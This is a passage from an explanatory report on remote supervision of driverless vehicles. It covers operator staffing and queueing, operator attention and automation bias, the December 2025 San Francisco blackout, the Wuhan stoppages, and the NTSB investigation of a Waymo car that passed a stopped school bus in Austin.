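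Tesla sets much lower limits. Its operators can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

### Letting the vehicle refuse or stop

A vehicle can avoid acting on old commands if each command has an expiry time. In its letter to Markey, May Mobility mentions controls that prevent its vehicles from carrying out expired commands, but doesn't say how long a command remains valid. The clock should start when the camera captured the frame that the operator was looking at. If it starts when the operator presses a key, a command based on a ten-second-old picture counts as new. The command therefore has to carry the frame's time stamp back to the vehicle.

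If the operator's advice expires too soon, the vehicle discards good answers and stays stopped in the road while it requests new ones, but a long expiry time lets it act on advice after conditions have changed. The best length depends on the advice. "The cones close the right lane" may stay true all day, while "the gap is clear" may be false after a second.

Local autonomy solves much of this problem, because the ADS is usually good at tracking fast-changing things such as cars and cyclists. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on stale guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The danger remains when something changes quickly and the software can't interpret it, such as a police officer's gesture. The officer may wave the taxi forward and then raise a hand to stop it while the operator's answer is on its way. If the ADS requested help because it couldn't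 read the first signal, it may not be able to read the second. Markey's office has asked whether outdated information contributed to the school bus incident, which is discussed in a later section.

Losing the connection completely affects remote assistance and remote driving differently. If a Waymo car loses contact with remote assistance, its automated driving system (ADS) is still driving and can continue until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A remotely driven car without an ADS no longer has a driver, so it has to stop by itself, possibly in its lane.

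The designer of a remotely driven car must decide how long the signal must be gone before the car treats the connection as lost. If the car waits half a second at 50 km/h, it travels 7 metres without a driver, then another 32 metres while braking gently at 3 metres per second squared. A shorter wait saves a few metres but turns brief interruptions into sudden stops that a driver behind may not expect. Neumeier suggests allowing remote driving only on roads where test drives have found a good connection. This would prevent many of these stops, but vehicles would have no remote driver on other roads.

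## How many systems can one person supervise?

A vehicle may wait minutes for help if every operator is busy, whereas the network connection delays an answer by only a fraction of a second. How often such waits occur depends on how many vehicles share each operator, how often they need help, and whether they need it at the same time.

### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise effectively "fan-out." The simplest estimate is based on neglect time, which is how long a machine performs acceptably without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator has to spend on it before leaving it alone again.

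Suppose a delivery robot runs for 10 minutes after each 30-second interaction. Once the operator has dealt with it, they have 10 minutes before it needs them again, which is enough time to deal with 20 other robots (600 ÷ 30). Adding the first robot gives a fan-out of 21:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

This estimate is too high, partly because it assumes the operator can switch between robots instantly. If they need 20 seconds to understand each new scene, each robot takes 50 seconds of their time, and the fan-out falls to 13 (600 ÷ 50 + 1).

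The formula also assumes that the robots take turns perfectly, each needing help just as the operator finishes with another, but three may need help at once and then none for several minutes. If the times vary randomly around the same averages and switching takes no time, queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts that 21 robots would each wait about a minute and a half on average for the operator, and between three and four would be standing still at any moment. With 10 robots, the average wait falls to about 19 seconds, but the operator is idle more than half the time. The right number therefore depends on how long a machine can safely wait.

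In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used a drone simulation to add waiting times to the estimate. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation and didn't realise that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators only handled exceptions, the number fell by 36%. A car that explicitly requests help avoids much of this problem, but its operator still has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene.

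### Several requests at once

The ROADS study, in which Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide cars past roadworks, also tested how people handle requests that arrive together. The participants were 18 to 28 years old and had never controlled a vehicle remotely. They had 120 seconds to deal with one to four simultaneous requests, and could see two of the cars at once but guide only one.

| Simultaneous requests | Average workload rating, out of 20 |
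|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 9.5 |

With more requests, participants missed more of them, left cars waiting longer and guided them less accurately. The method of guiding the cars also made a large difference. Participants did best when they chose from paths the car suggested and worst when they drew paths with the mouse, especially with four requests. But the suggested paths always included a good one, and a car that needs help may not be able to suggest one.

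Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate, and perhaps two, because they say satisfaction was highest with two. But their results seem to show that participants were less satisfied with two requests than with one, since two scored higher on a scale where lower scores meant greater satisfaction. The case for a limit of three is also tentative, because performance worsened gradually and the participants were fresh, worked without network delay and saw only one kind of scene.

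An operator who can handle only three requests at once can still supervise more than three vehicles. One person might cover 40 cars that seldom need help, as long as few of them need it at the same time.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel with relevant experience to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain proposed a rule that may apply more widely: performance drops noticeably once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

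### Sharing a pool of operators

A company can pool its operators, as Waymo does, and send each request to whoever is free. If each vehicle in a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 sent one request an hour, and each request took 30 seconds to answer, the fleet would generate 25 hours of work every hour (3,000 × 30 seconds), which would keep 25 operators busy on average.

Twenty-five operators would not be enough, because they could never catch up after a busy minute. A standard queueing formula gives the waiting times for larger teams, assuming that requests from vehicles arrive independently and that answer times vary randomly.

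| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 23 seconds |
| 28 | 46% | 5 seconds |
| 30 | 25% | 1.5 seconds |
| 35 | 4% | 0.1 seconds |

A few extra operators nearly eliminate the wait. Under the 70% rule from the Navy experiment, this example would need 36 operators, so a team large enough to avoid overworking people would also answer almost immediately.

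Much of this efficiency comes from pooling. If each of the 35 operators instead handled a separate group of 86 vehicles, the average wait would be about a minute, because one operator could have three requests while another had none.

If the number of requests quadruples to 200 a minute, the fleet needs 100 operators. If only 70 are on duty, they can answer 140 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

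The queue grows more slowly as more vehicles stand still, because a waiting vehicle doesn't run into new problems. If every vehicle waits for its answer, the number standing still levels off at about 900, or 30% of the fleet, and each stop lasts more than six minutes. On a real street, some vehicles would resolve their own questions and leave the queue, while others would block the vehicles behind them, which would then need help too.

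Requests that share a cause also tend to arrive together, which makes staffing harder even if the average stays the same. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed a method for staffing a remote support centre whose requests arrive in batches. In the invented fleet, independent requests would typically keep between 20 and 30 operators busy. If the same requests arrived in batches of 20, the typical range would be about 9 to 41.

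### Seventy operators and 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote operators on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one operator for every 43 cars. That figure includes the senior emergency team, so fewer than 70 were available for ordinary questions. But some of the cars would have been parked or charging.

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) presents the ratio of about 70 agents to 3,000 cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations by themselves and are not simply remote-controlled. The second point is right, because if all 3,000 cars were driving, each would get an average of only 84 seconds of a person's attention an hour, even if every agent was constantly busy.

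The ratio is much less informative about how often the cars need help. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles for each hour an operator is on duty. If an answer takes 30 seconds, a ratio of 70 operators to 3,000 cars is consistent with operators giving one every three miles, and also with their giving one every 300 miles and being idle nearly all the time.

The number of requests for help would settle the question, but none of the seven companies would give it to Markey. May Mobility argued that its rate keeps changing and that figures from different companies aren't comparable. McNamara said the raw number isn't a meaningful measure of Waymo's driving system because most requests resolve before anyone answers.

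McNamara's objection is reasonable, but it applies to only one way of counting. Waymo could instead report how many answers its operators give per thousand miles and how long its cars wait for those answers. It already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. A common definition would also address much of May Mobility's objection.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. At 4,500 cars, Waymo would need 105 operators to keep the same ratio of cars to operators. But 70 operators would have no more work than before if each car needed a third less help.

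### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told state regulators that the cars wait for the answer.

At first, this caution caused few problems. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual. Operators fell behind, and some cars stood at dark intersections on already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and worked faster to park the cars or return them to their depots.

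*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Stopped cars also delayed public transport in at least seven places, in one case for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved had to wait in a separate queue. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually Mayor Lurie contacted the company directly.

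Most reports of blocked streets came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Ending new trips stops the problem from growing, but it doesn't clear cars that are already stuck.

Waymo at first refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled during a blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A summary of a March hearing published by SFCTA, a local agency, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also gives the number of stalled robotaxis as over 1,500, but this figure seems to count stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

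The number of stops is a rough measure of the disruption. It includes some cars that were only stuck in traffic, and it counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. Waymo has not said how long the stops lasted.

### Why the operators fell behind

Waymo's operators fell behind because too many requests arrived within a short time, while they were also serving other cities. If all 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, and almost certainly fewer did, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes for each of 70 operators. That would have been manageable if spread over the whole day.

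Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper said at the March hearing that the company had wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. That is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but Waymo could have stopped accepting new ones earlier. Another Waymo manager said the power company's forecasts of when the lights would return had been too optimistic.

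The order in which operators answer requests can matter as much as the number of requests. Soon after the outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting and assignment of requests could have worsened the delays. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a jam is tenth in the queue, operators may answer requests from nine cars that can't move before they reach the one that can. A system that treats each car separately won't detect that one is blocking the others.

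Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. Staff can now mark a whole region as having no power, and Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars there no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also told supervisors that it had trained more hotline staff and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

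The regional marking is probably the change that would help most in another blackout. In December, operators had to answer nearly the same question for hundreds of cars, one intersection at a time. Now one person can tell the whole fleet that the power is out in an area. But this works only if the cars can cross dark intersections safely without asking an operator to confirm, and it won't help in an emergency that Waymo hasn't prepared for.

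San Francisco's city supervisors wanted to know whether Waymo would have enough remote operators for another power cut. Waymo declined to give them the ratio of operators to cars or say when it would expand its capacity. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for a workforce that could grow quickly in an emergency, but objected to relying on operators in the Philippines. Distant staff have an advantage in a power cut, however, because the same outage can't shut down their workplace, whereas Waymo's facilities in San Francisco had lost power by about 3 pm.

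### Mass stoppages in 2026

In the largest known stoppage of 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March. They were run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu. Some stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. According to GDN Online, police said that passengers could open the doors and that nobody was hurt, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

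Police attributed the stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan to a "system failure". If the cars could not move, extra remote operators could not have restarted them, but extra staff could have answered passengers' calls sooner. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes a passenger who called more than a dozen times over 30 minutes before reaching customer service, which told him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to safety.

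After an outage stopped Baidu's cars, China stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles and told local governments to review safety more thoroughly, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Chinese regulators had long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but had loosened this rule before the outage. Returning to the old ratio would not prevent a failure that stops every car at once.

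Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). More remote operators would have helped little, because some of the cars had run out of battery and could not be recharged remotely. Such a case calls for more tow trucks and people on the street, though they may be stuck in the same traffic.

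### Can better software make up for fewer people?

Some commercial models propose one remote operator for more than 30 vehicles, according to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation from Coventry University. The researchers argue that many such plans wrongly assume a remote operator can easily replace a safety driver in the car. Divided attention, weaker situation awareness and unreliable connections all make it harder to intervene in time. They recommend asking which remote tasks are appropriate for people, not just which are technically possible.

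This criticism applies most strongly to remote monitoring and remote driving. One person cannot watch 30 live videos closely enough to notice a danger developing in one of them, or drive two cars at once. The criticism applies less to a request-based service such as Waymo's, where more cars add work mainly by sending more requests. But such a service relies on the car to detect when it needs help, and with few operators per car, nobody is watching for the cases it misses.

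The companies reply that better software reduces the need for help. McNamara expects requests per mile at Waymo to keep falling, and staffing levels to change accordingly.

The average rate of requests may keep falling as the software learns to handle common situations, but a larger share of the remaining requests may then come from blackouts, storms and other rare events that affect many cars at once. If so, a company that cut its staff in line with the average would be less prepared for such an event than before.

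### What an average ratio leaves out

Two companies with one operator for every 43 cars could differ greatly in how prepared they are for an emergency. Suppose each has 3,000 cars and 70 operators. If normal requests keep 25 operators busy at the first company, it can handle 2.8 times its usual demand before a lasting backlog forms. The second company can handle less than 1.2 times its usual demand if normal requests already keep 60 operators busy.

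Demand can also rise in several places at once. On the day of the San Francisco outage, the city's emergency line received about 40% more calls than usual, and the fire department received 58% more. Those services therefore had less time to move stalled cars when Waymo had the most of them.

A company could keep more operators on duty to handle surges. But if the invented fleet always had the 100 operators it needs for a fourfold surge, they would normally be idle three-quarters of the time, which is expensive and can make people bored and inattentive. The company could instead train other employees to help in an emergency, though they would need regular practice.

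A company can also reduce demand by sending information to the whole fleet, as Waymo now does in blackouts, or by refusing new trips once waiting times pass a set limit. The limit has to be low enough to leave time for the cars already on the road to park. Regulators could test these measures by simulating a surge and measuring how long the last car waits, how many cars block a lane in the meantime, and how quickly someone answers the emergency hotline.

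## Does attention hold, and when do operators trust the machine too much or too little?

Extra operators on standby for a surge have little to do on a normal shift, and their attention may fade. But an operator who misses a problem hasn't necessarily stopped watching. Suppose a driverless taxi stops behind a parked van because its software has mistaken the van for the end of a traffic queue. An operator could fail to help for three different reasons:

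- After an hour of uneventful watching, the operator doesn't notice that the taxi has stopped. This is the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare events as time on watch passes.
- The operator notices the stop but has watched so passively that they can't tell how it came about or what will happen next.
- The operator sees the van clearly, reads "Waiting in queue" on the screen and believes it. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output or framing without enough checking.

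A louder alarm might help in the first case, but would do nothing in the third.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Research on vigilance began in the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth investigated why sonar operators missed weak signs of submarines towards the end of their watch, according to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023). In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a clock hand and responded to its occasional jumps. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) reports that performance on many such tasks falls substantially during sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. It adds that these tasks are often dull and easy, so the results may not apply to busier jobs.

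In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they detected. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

Researchers disagree about why vigilance fades. Some think sustained watching uses up attention faster than it recovers, so people need breaks. Others think people have too little to do and get bored, so they need more activity. The stress the drivers reported fits the first view better, but a well-known experiment on supervising drones gives some support to the second.

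In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had 30 people each supervise four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles mostly ran themselves and needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants could read, eat, talk and use their phones. They gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22%, and ignored the screen for 44%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

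Over the same four hours, participants generally got faster at responding to the system's prompts. Their fading attention therefore didn't stop them from responding, but it could have stopped them from noticing a problem that the system hadn't reported.

The second-best participant scored only 1% below the best, despite being distracted for much more of the time. Mastracchio and colleagues report that this person was distracted for almost a third of the time, but Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues report 45% in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. The higher figure is more plausible because the best performer was distracted for only about 10% of the time, while the other four of the top five were distracted for more than a third.

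This participant looked back at the screen periodically, and Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently. That worked partly because the simulation was slow. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map and only one new target appeared each hour, so a glance every few minutes was usually enough, but it would not be enough for a car approaching a fire scene.

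### Noticing without understanding

People can also lose track of a situation because a machine has been making the decisions. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system. When the system failed, people who had relied on it heavily decided more slowly and had worse situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the change from actively working through the information to passively receiving it.

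This differs from the vigilance decrement because the person knows that something has failed. An alarm can direct them to the right screen, but they still lack the understanding they would have built by making the decisions themselves.

The best recent measurements from a real vehicle concern remote drivers who had stopped watching it. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes tests of a 40-tonne automated truck at a car factory in north-east England. At some points on the route, a remote driver had to make a "go" or "no go" decision, and at others the truck stopped and handed over control. The remote drivers either watched the truck continuously or read on a tablet until it needed them.

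| Average time after a request | Watching the truck | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First movement or spoken response | 2.9 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| Decision, or start of remote driving | 6.1 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Reading delayed the decision by about four seconds, partly because the readers had to put down the tablet. After their first response, they took another 2.1 seconds to decide, compared with 3.2 seconds for those who had been watching. The readers may have started studying the scene while putting the tablet down, or they may have decided with less checking. The researchers measured times and eye movements but not whether the decisions were right, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

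Operators may get worse at passive monitoring after long experience with a reliable vehicle. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, a study of on-board operators by Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, calls for research into how to maintain situation awareness over time, especially as operators become more confident in what the vehicles can do.

### Agreeing with bad advice

Automation bias can affect someone who is alert and has all the facts on the screen. In the Tatasciore (2024) experiment described earlier, the 131 students choosing between unmanned vehicles accepted about 27% of the software adviser's wrong recommendations, or roughly 14 of the 50 each student received in a two-hour session. They also rejected about 12% of the correct ones.

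Only part of that 27% is bias, because participants also chose the wrong vehicle about 17% of the time in 20 practice missions without the adviser. When the adviser was wrong, it seems to have raised their error rate by about ten percentage points. The true effect may be larger, since participants probably improved after the practice missions.

Participants were right on about 84% of missions with the adviser and 83% of practice missions without it. Their average decision time fell from about 14 seconds to 11. The advice saved time but did little for accuracy, because the harm from wrong advice nearly cancelled out the benefit of correct advice.

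Participants who saw the adviser's confidence accepted 36% of the wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident", compared with 26% of those labelled "somewhat confident". Their greater trust in highly confident advice was reasonable, because they had learned that it was right 90% of the time. Someone who trusts a reliable system to a reasonable degree will still accept some of its rare confident mistakes.

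### Two ways to lose trust

The kind of error a machine makes affects how people come to distrust it. Yamani (2025) presented an experiment on drone collision warnings in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) have since published it in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. The warning system was either perfect or 70% reliable. In some conditions its errors were mainly false alarms, and in others mainly missed dangers.

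False alarms were more likely to make participants ignore warnings, while missed dangers were more likely to make them doubt the system when it was silent. Both kinds of error reduced participants' trust ratings by similar amounts, so a company couldn't tell from a trust questionnaire which problem it had. Yamani acknowledges that the study's error rate of about 30% is unrealistically high.

If the same pattern holds for driverless cars, operators who get many unnecessary help requests will start to dismiss requests, and operators whose cars sometimes fail without sending one will keep checking cars that are fine.

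### How a question steers its answer

When a car sends a request for help, its software has already classified the problem. In the school bus case, the Waymo car sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" before passing the bus. The operator answered "No", according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

That question combines two others, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A "no" could mean that it isn't a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the operator can't see any signals, and these answers should lead to different actions. The question also directs the operator's attention to the bus, so they could answer correctly without looking for a child about to cross.

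A yes-or-no question can also hide a more basic error in how the ADS has interpreted the scene. Suppose a police officer has closed a street, but the ADS has detected only some cones and sends the operator the question "Do the cones close the left lane?" The operator looks at the cones and correctly answers "no", and the taxi drives towards the officer. If the question had been "What is happening ahead?", the operator would probably have mentioned the officer.

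Open questions take longer to answer, and the software may misinterpret the reply. A reasonable compromise would be to ask about the object and its signals separately, with buttons for "can't tell" and "something else is wrong". The last button matters most because it lets the operator reject the question.

No experiment described here compared different wordings of a request. A company could do this cheaply by showing operators the same recordings and asking opposite questions, such as "Is the lane clear?" and "Is the lane blocked?" If many operators answer "yes" to both, the wording is influencing them.

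### Stepping in when nothing is wrong

Operators can also intervene when a vehicle doesn't need help. Bogg and Birrell measured this in the monitoring experiment described earlier, in which 24 people could call another operator to a stuck vehicle. Each participant did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles.

The vehicles stopped for about 20 seconds on average. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop designed to make participants consider intervening. In some of these, the vehicle sent a request for help. In others, it stayed still after a light turned green, got blocked at a junction, or stopped without explanation. The longer stops lasted 51 seconds on average.

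Bogg and Birrell also recorded where participants intervened needlessly:

| Reason for the stop | Share of needless interventions | Average length of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 seconds |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 seconds |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 seconds |

The longer a vehicle stopped, the more likely participants were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Bogg and Birrell explain this partly by "action bias", a preference for doing something over waiting, and partly by the mental tension that an unfinished event creates. A simpler explanation is that the stops designed to prompt an intervention were much longer than the others, so it was sensible to treat a long stop as suspicious. Participants also faced no penalty for a needless call, because nobody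 took over the vehicle.

Participants also intervened more often when the amber border was missing, both in the half of those events that called for an intervention and in the half that did not (p = 0.004 and p = 0.002).

Without the amber, the border kept its previous colour. If that was green, which participants had learned meant "not stopped", the border contradicted the timer beside it. Participants may then have intervened because the vehicle seemed to be malfunctioning, rather than because they lacked the amber's reassurance. A useful follow-up would compare amber with a neutral border colour that doesn't indicate the vehicle's status.

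*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell's main report on the same experiment, found that people watching only three vehicles tended to micromanage them and hand over control unnecessarily. Participants monitored best with five to seven vehicles. These figures apply only to monitoring, since another operator was supposed to help the vehicles. No trial lasted long enough to show what happens after an hour.

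The four-hour drone experiments show a similar tendency. Mkrtchyan and colleagues' participants spent 14.6% of their time operating the system, about seven times as much as the task required. In the earlier experiment by Mastracchio and colleagues, people who did more found targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking those targets automatically. Extra activity can keep operators alert but also interfere with tasks the machine does better alone.

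### Breaks and calls for help

The most obvious remedy for the vigilance decrement is a shorter watch. The simulated drive suggests that the decline can begin well within 40 minutes, so May Mobility's break after every 75 minutes might come too late for someone who only watches. But its operators also do other work, and none of these experiments tested which schedule is best for them.

Changing operators more often would reduce fatigue, but operators would more often start without knowing what has just happened. The outgoing operator could stay for a few minutes to point out anything unusual, though the company would have to pay two people for that time.

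Calling operators only when a car needs them avoids long watches. The truck experiment suggests that operators who were reading beforehand would take about four seconds longer to decide. That delay is usually acceptable for a car stopped on a quiet street, but not for one in a fast lane. This approach also leaves nobody watching for problems the car misses.

### Alerts and test events

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to reproduce the strategy of the participant who had succeeded by looking back periodically. Nine students each supervised drones in two four-hour sessions, one of which included chimes reminding them to check the screen. The chimes did not improve their scores. Several students were already watching the screen and found the chimes confusing because they couldn't tell what they were for.

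These students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment, so the test was not fair. The most distracted student scored above the group average with the chimes and below it without them. But this student's own score was lower with the chimes, perhaps because that session came first. One person's results can't show whether chimes help people who are easily distracted.

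A company could instead insert test events, such as a recording of a stuck car, among the live videos. This would give operators something to find and show the company who was missing problems. But even a simpler check used on railways can fail. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) explains that drivers who must regularly press a button or pedal to show they are alert can learn to do so automatically, even when no longer fully aware of what is happening.

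A good test event would therefore have to look like a real one and require a judgement. If test events are too frequent, operators may start to see problems that aren't there and intervene needlessly. The tests also take time from real requests, so the company should suspend them when requests surge.

### Second opinions

If two people checking the same machine would each detect 80 of 100 failures alone, and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only four. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that explain why they may miss more. Participants did several tasks at once, including checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner.

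People who shared the checking and expected only the team to be assessed made fewer checks, and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. In the example above, each person would find 60 instead of 80, and together they would find about 84. In the experiments, these pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they checked as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

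A second opinion on a remote operator's decision should therefore come from someone who answers without seeing that decision and whose answers the company also reviews. This doubles the work and makes the car wait for the slower person, so it makes most sense for decisions that could put someone in danger.

### AI assistants

An AI model could describe the scene to the operator or suggest an answer. The closest evidence of how this affects decisions comes from *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), in which people again chose between unmanned vehicles, with and without recommendations. With recommendations, they decided faster and more accurately but were worse at judging whether the system's information was correct.

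Extra information made people faster with or without a recommendation, but it significantly improved their choices only when they also had one. Leaving out the recommendation would therefore not solve the problem. Designers have to choose between better decisions on average and closer checking of the cases in which the machine is wrong.

A written summary of the scene can mislead the operator even if it doesn't suggest an answer. "Boxes in lane, nobody nearby" influences what the operator looks for and implies that the assistant has checked for people. If the assistant relies on the same detections as the ADS, it will also miss the lorry driver crouching behind the boxes. The operator may then mistake the two systems' agreement for independent confirmation. An assistant that analyses the original video separately would be more useful, though it could still make some of the same mistakes.

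The operator could also answer first and see the assistant's answer only if it differs. This would keep the operator's first judgement independent and add a delay only when the two disagreed. But if the assistant were usually right, operators might answer carelessly and rely on it to flag their mistakes, much as people in the paired experiments checked less when they had a partner.

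## What went wrong in cases that were investigated?

Most wrong answers from remote operators leave no public record because nobody outside the company notices any consequences. In a few cases, a bus camera filmed the result, a car hit something, or people died, and investigators worked out what the operator had seen and done. The case most like everyday remote assistance involved a Waymo car and a school bus in Austin, Texas.

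### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms stuck out towards the middle of the road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

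Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its question about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals, and while it waited, another car overtook it on the right. A remote operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, does not cover what was on the operator's screen or why the operator answered "No", so any explanation is conjecture for now. The three cars beside the bus drove between it and the Waymo car, and may have hidden the stop arms just as the operator looked. The operator could also have glanced at the flashing lights during the dark part of their cycle. Four drivers had gone past the bus by then, which could have made it look as if the signals were off. Or the operator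 may have understood the scene and pressed the wrong button. A replay would help if the stop arms were hidden, but it would not prevent a wrong button press.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether a slow connection had given the operator outdated information. An ordinary delay is an unlikely cause, because the car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question. The bus's signals had therefore probably been on for some seconds, and they were still on when the car drove away. Only a frozen or badly delayed picture would have shown the bus with its signals off.

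The operator worked in Michigan and so probably held a US driving licence, though the NTSB has not established this. The case is therefore poor evidence against Waymo's centres in the Philippines.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing its findings before then.

### Why the car accepted a wrong answer

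All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office quotes Waymo as saying only that its automated driving system "can also reject" suggestions, which is more cautious than Zoox's wording.

The assurance is believable for some kinds of advice. If an operator draws a path through a parked van, the ADS detects the van and can refuse. In Austin, the car could pass the bus without hitting anything, and it did, so a collision check would not have rejected the operator's answer. Passing was dangerous because the lights and stop arms meant that a child might be about to cross. The ADS had asked for help interpreting those signals, so it had no firm judgment of its own to weigh against the operator's "No".

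Markey's office is right to doubt the companies' claim that the ADS catches every wrong answer, because it accepted one in this incident. One incident isn't enough to tell how often the ADS catches wrong answers. A company could report that rate by having reviewers identify the wrong answers in a sample and count how many its vehicles rejected.

A mistaken "No" was also far more serious than a mistaken "Yes", because it sent the empty car past a bus that was loading children. The other error would have kept the car waiting for perhaps a minute. The car could therefore be designed to accept "Yes" from one operator but require a second to confirm "No". Both operators could miss a stop arm that was out of view, but the second would look a few seconds later, when another car blocking the view might have gone.

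### An earlier fault in the software

Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before, for a different reason, which Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS is designed not to block buses and other vehicles that have priority. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its signals were still active.

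Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault and no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November. The Austin operator answered "No" eight weeks later, so the fault described in the recall does not explain that answer. The operator's mistake also does not explain the earlier incidents, in which the software resumed driving based on its own calculation.

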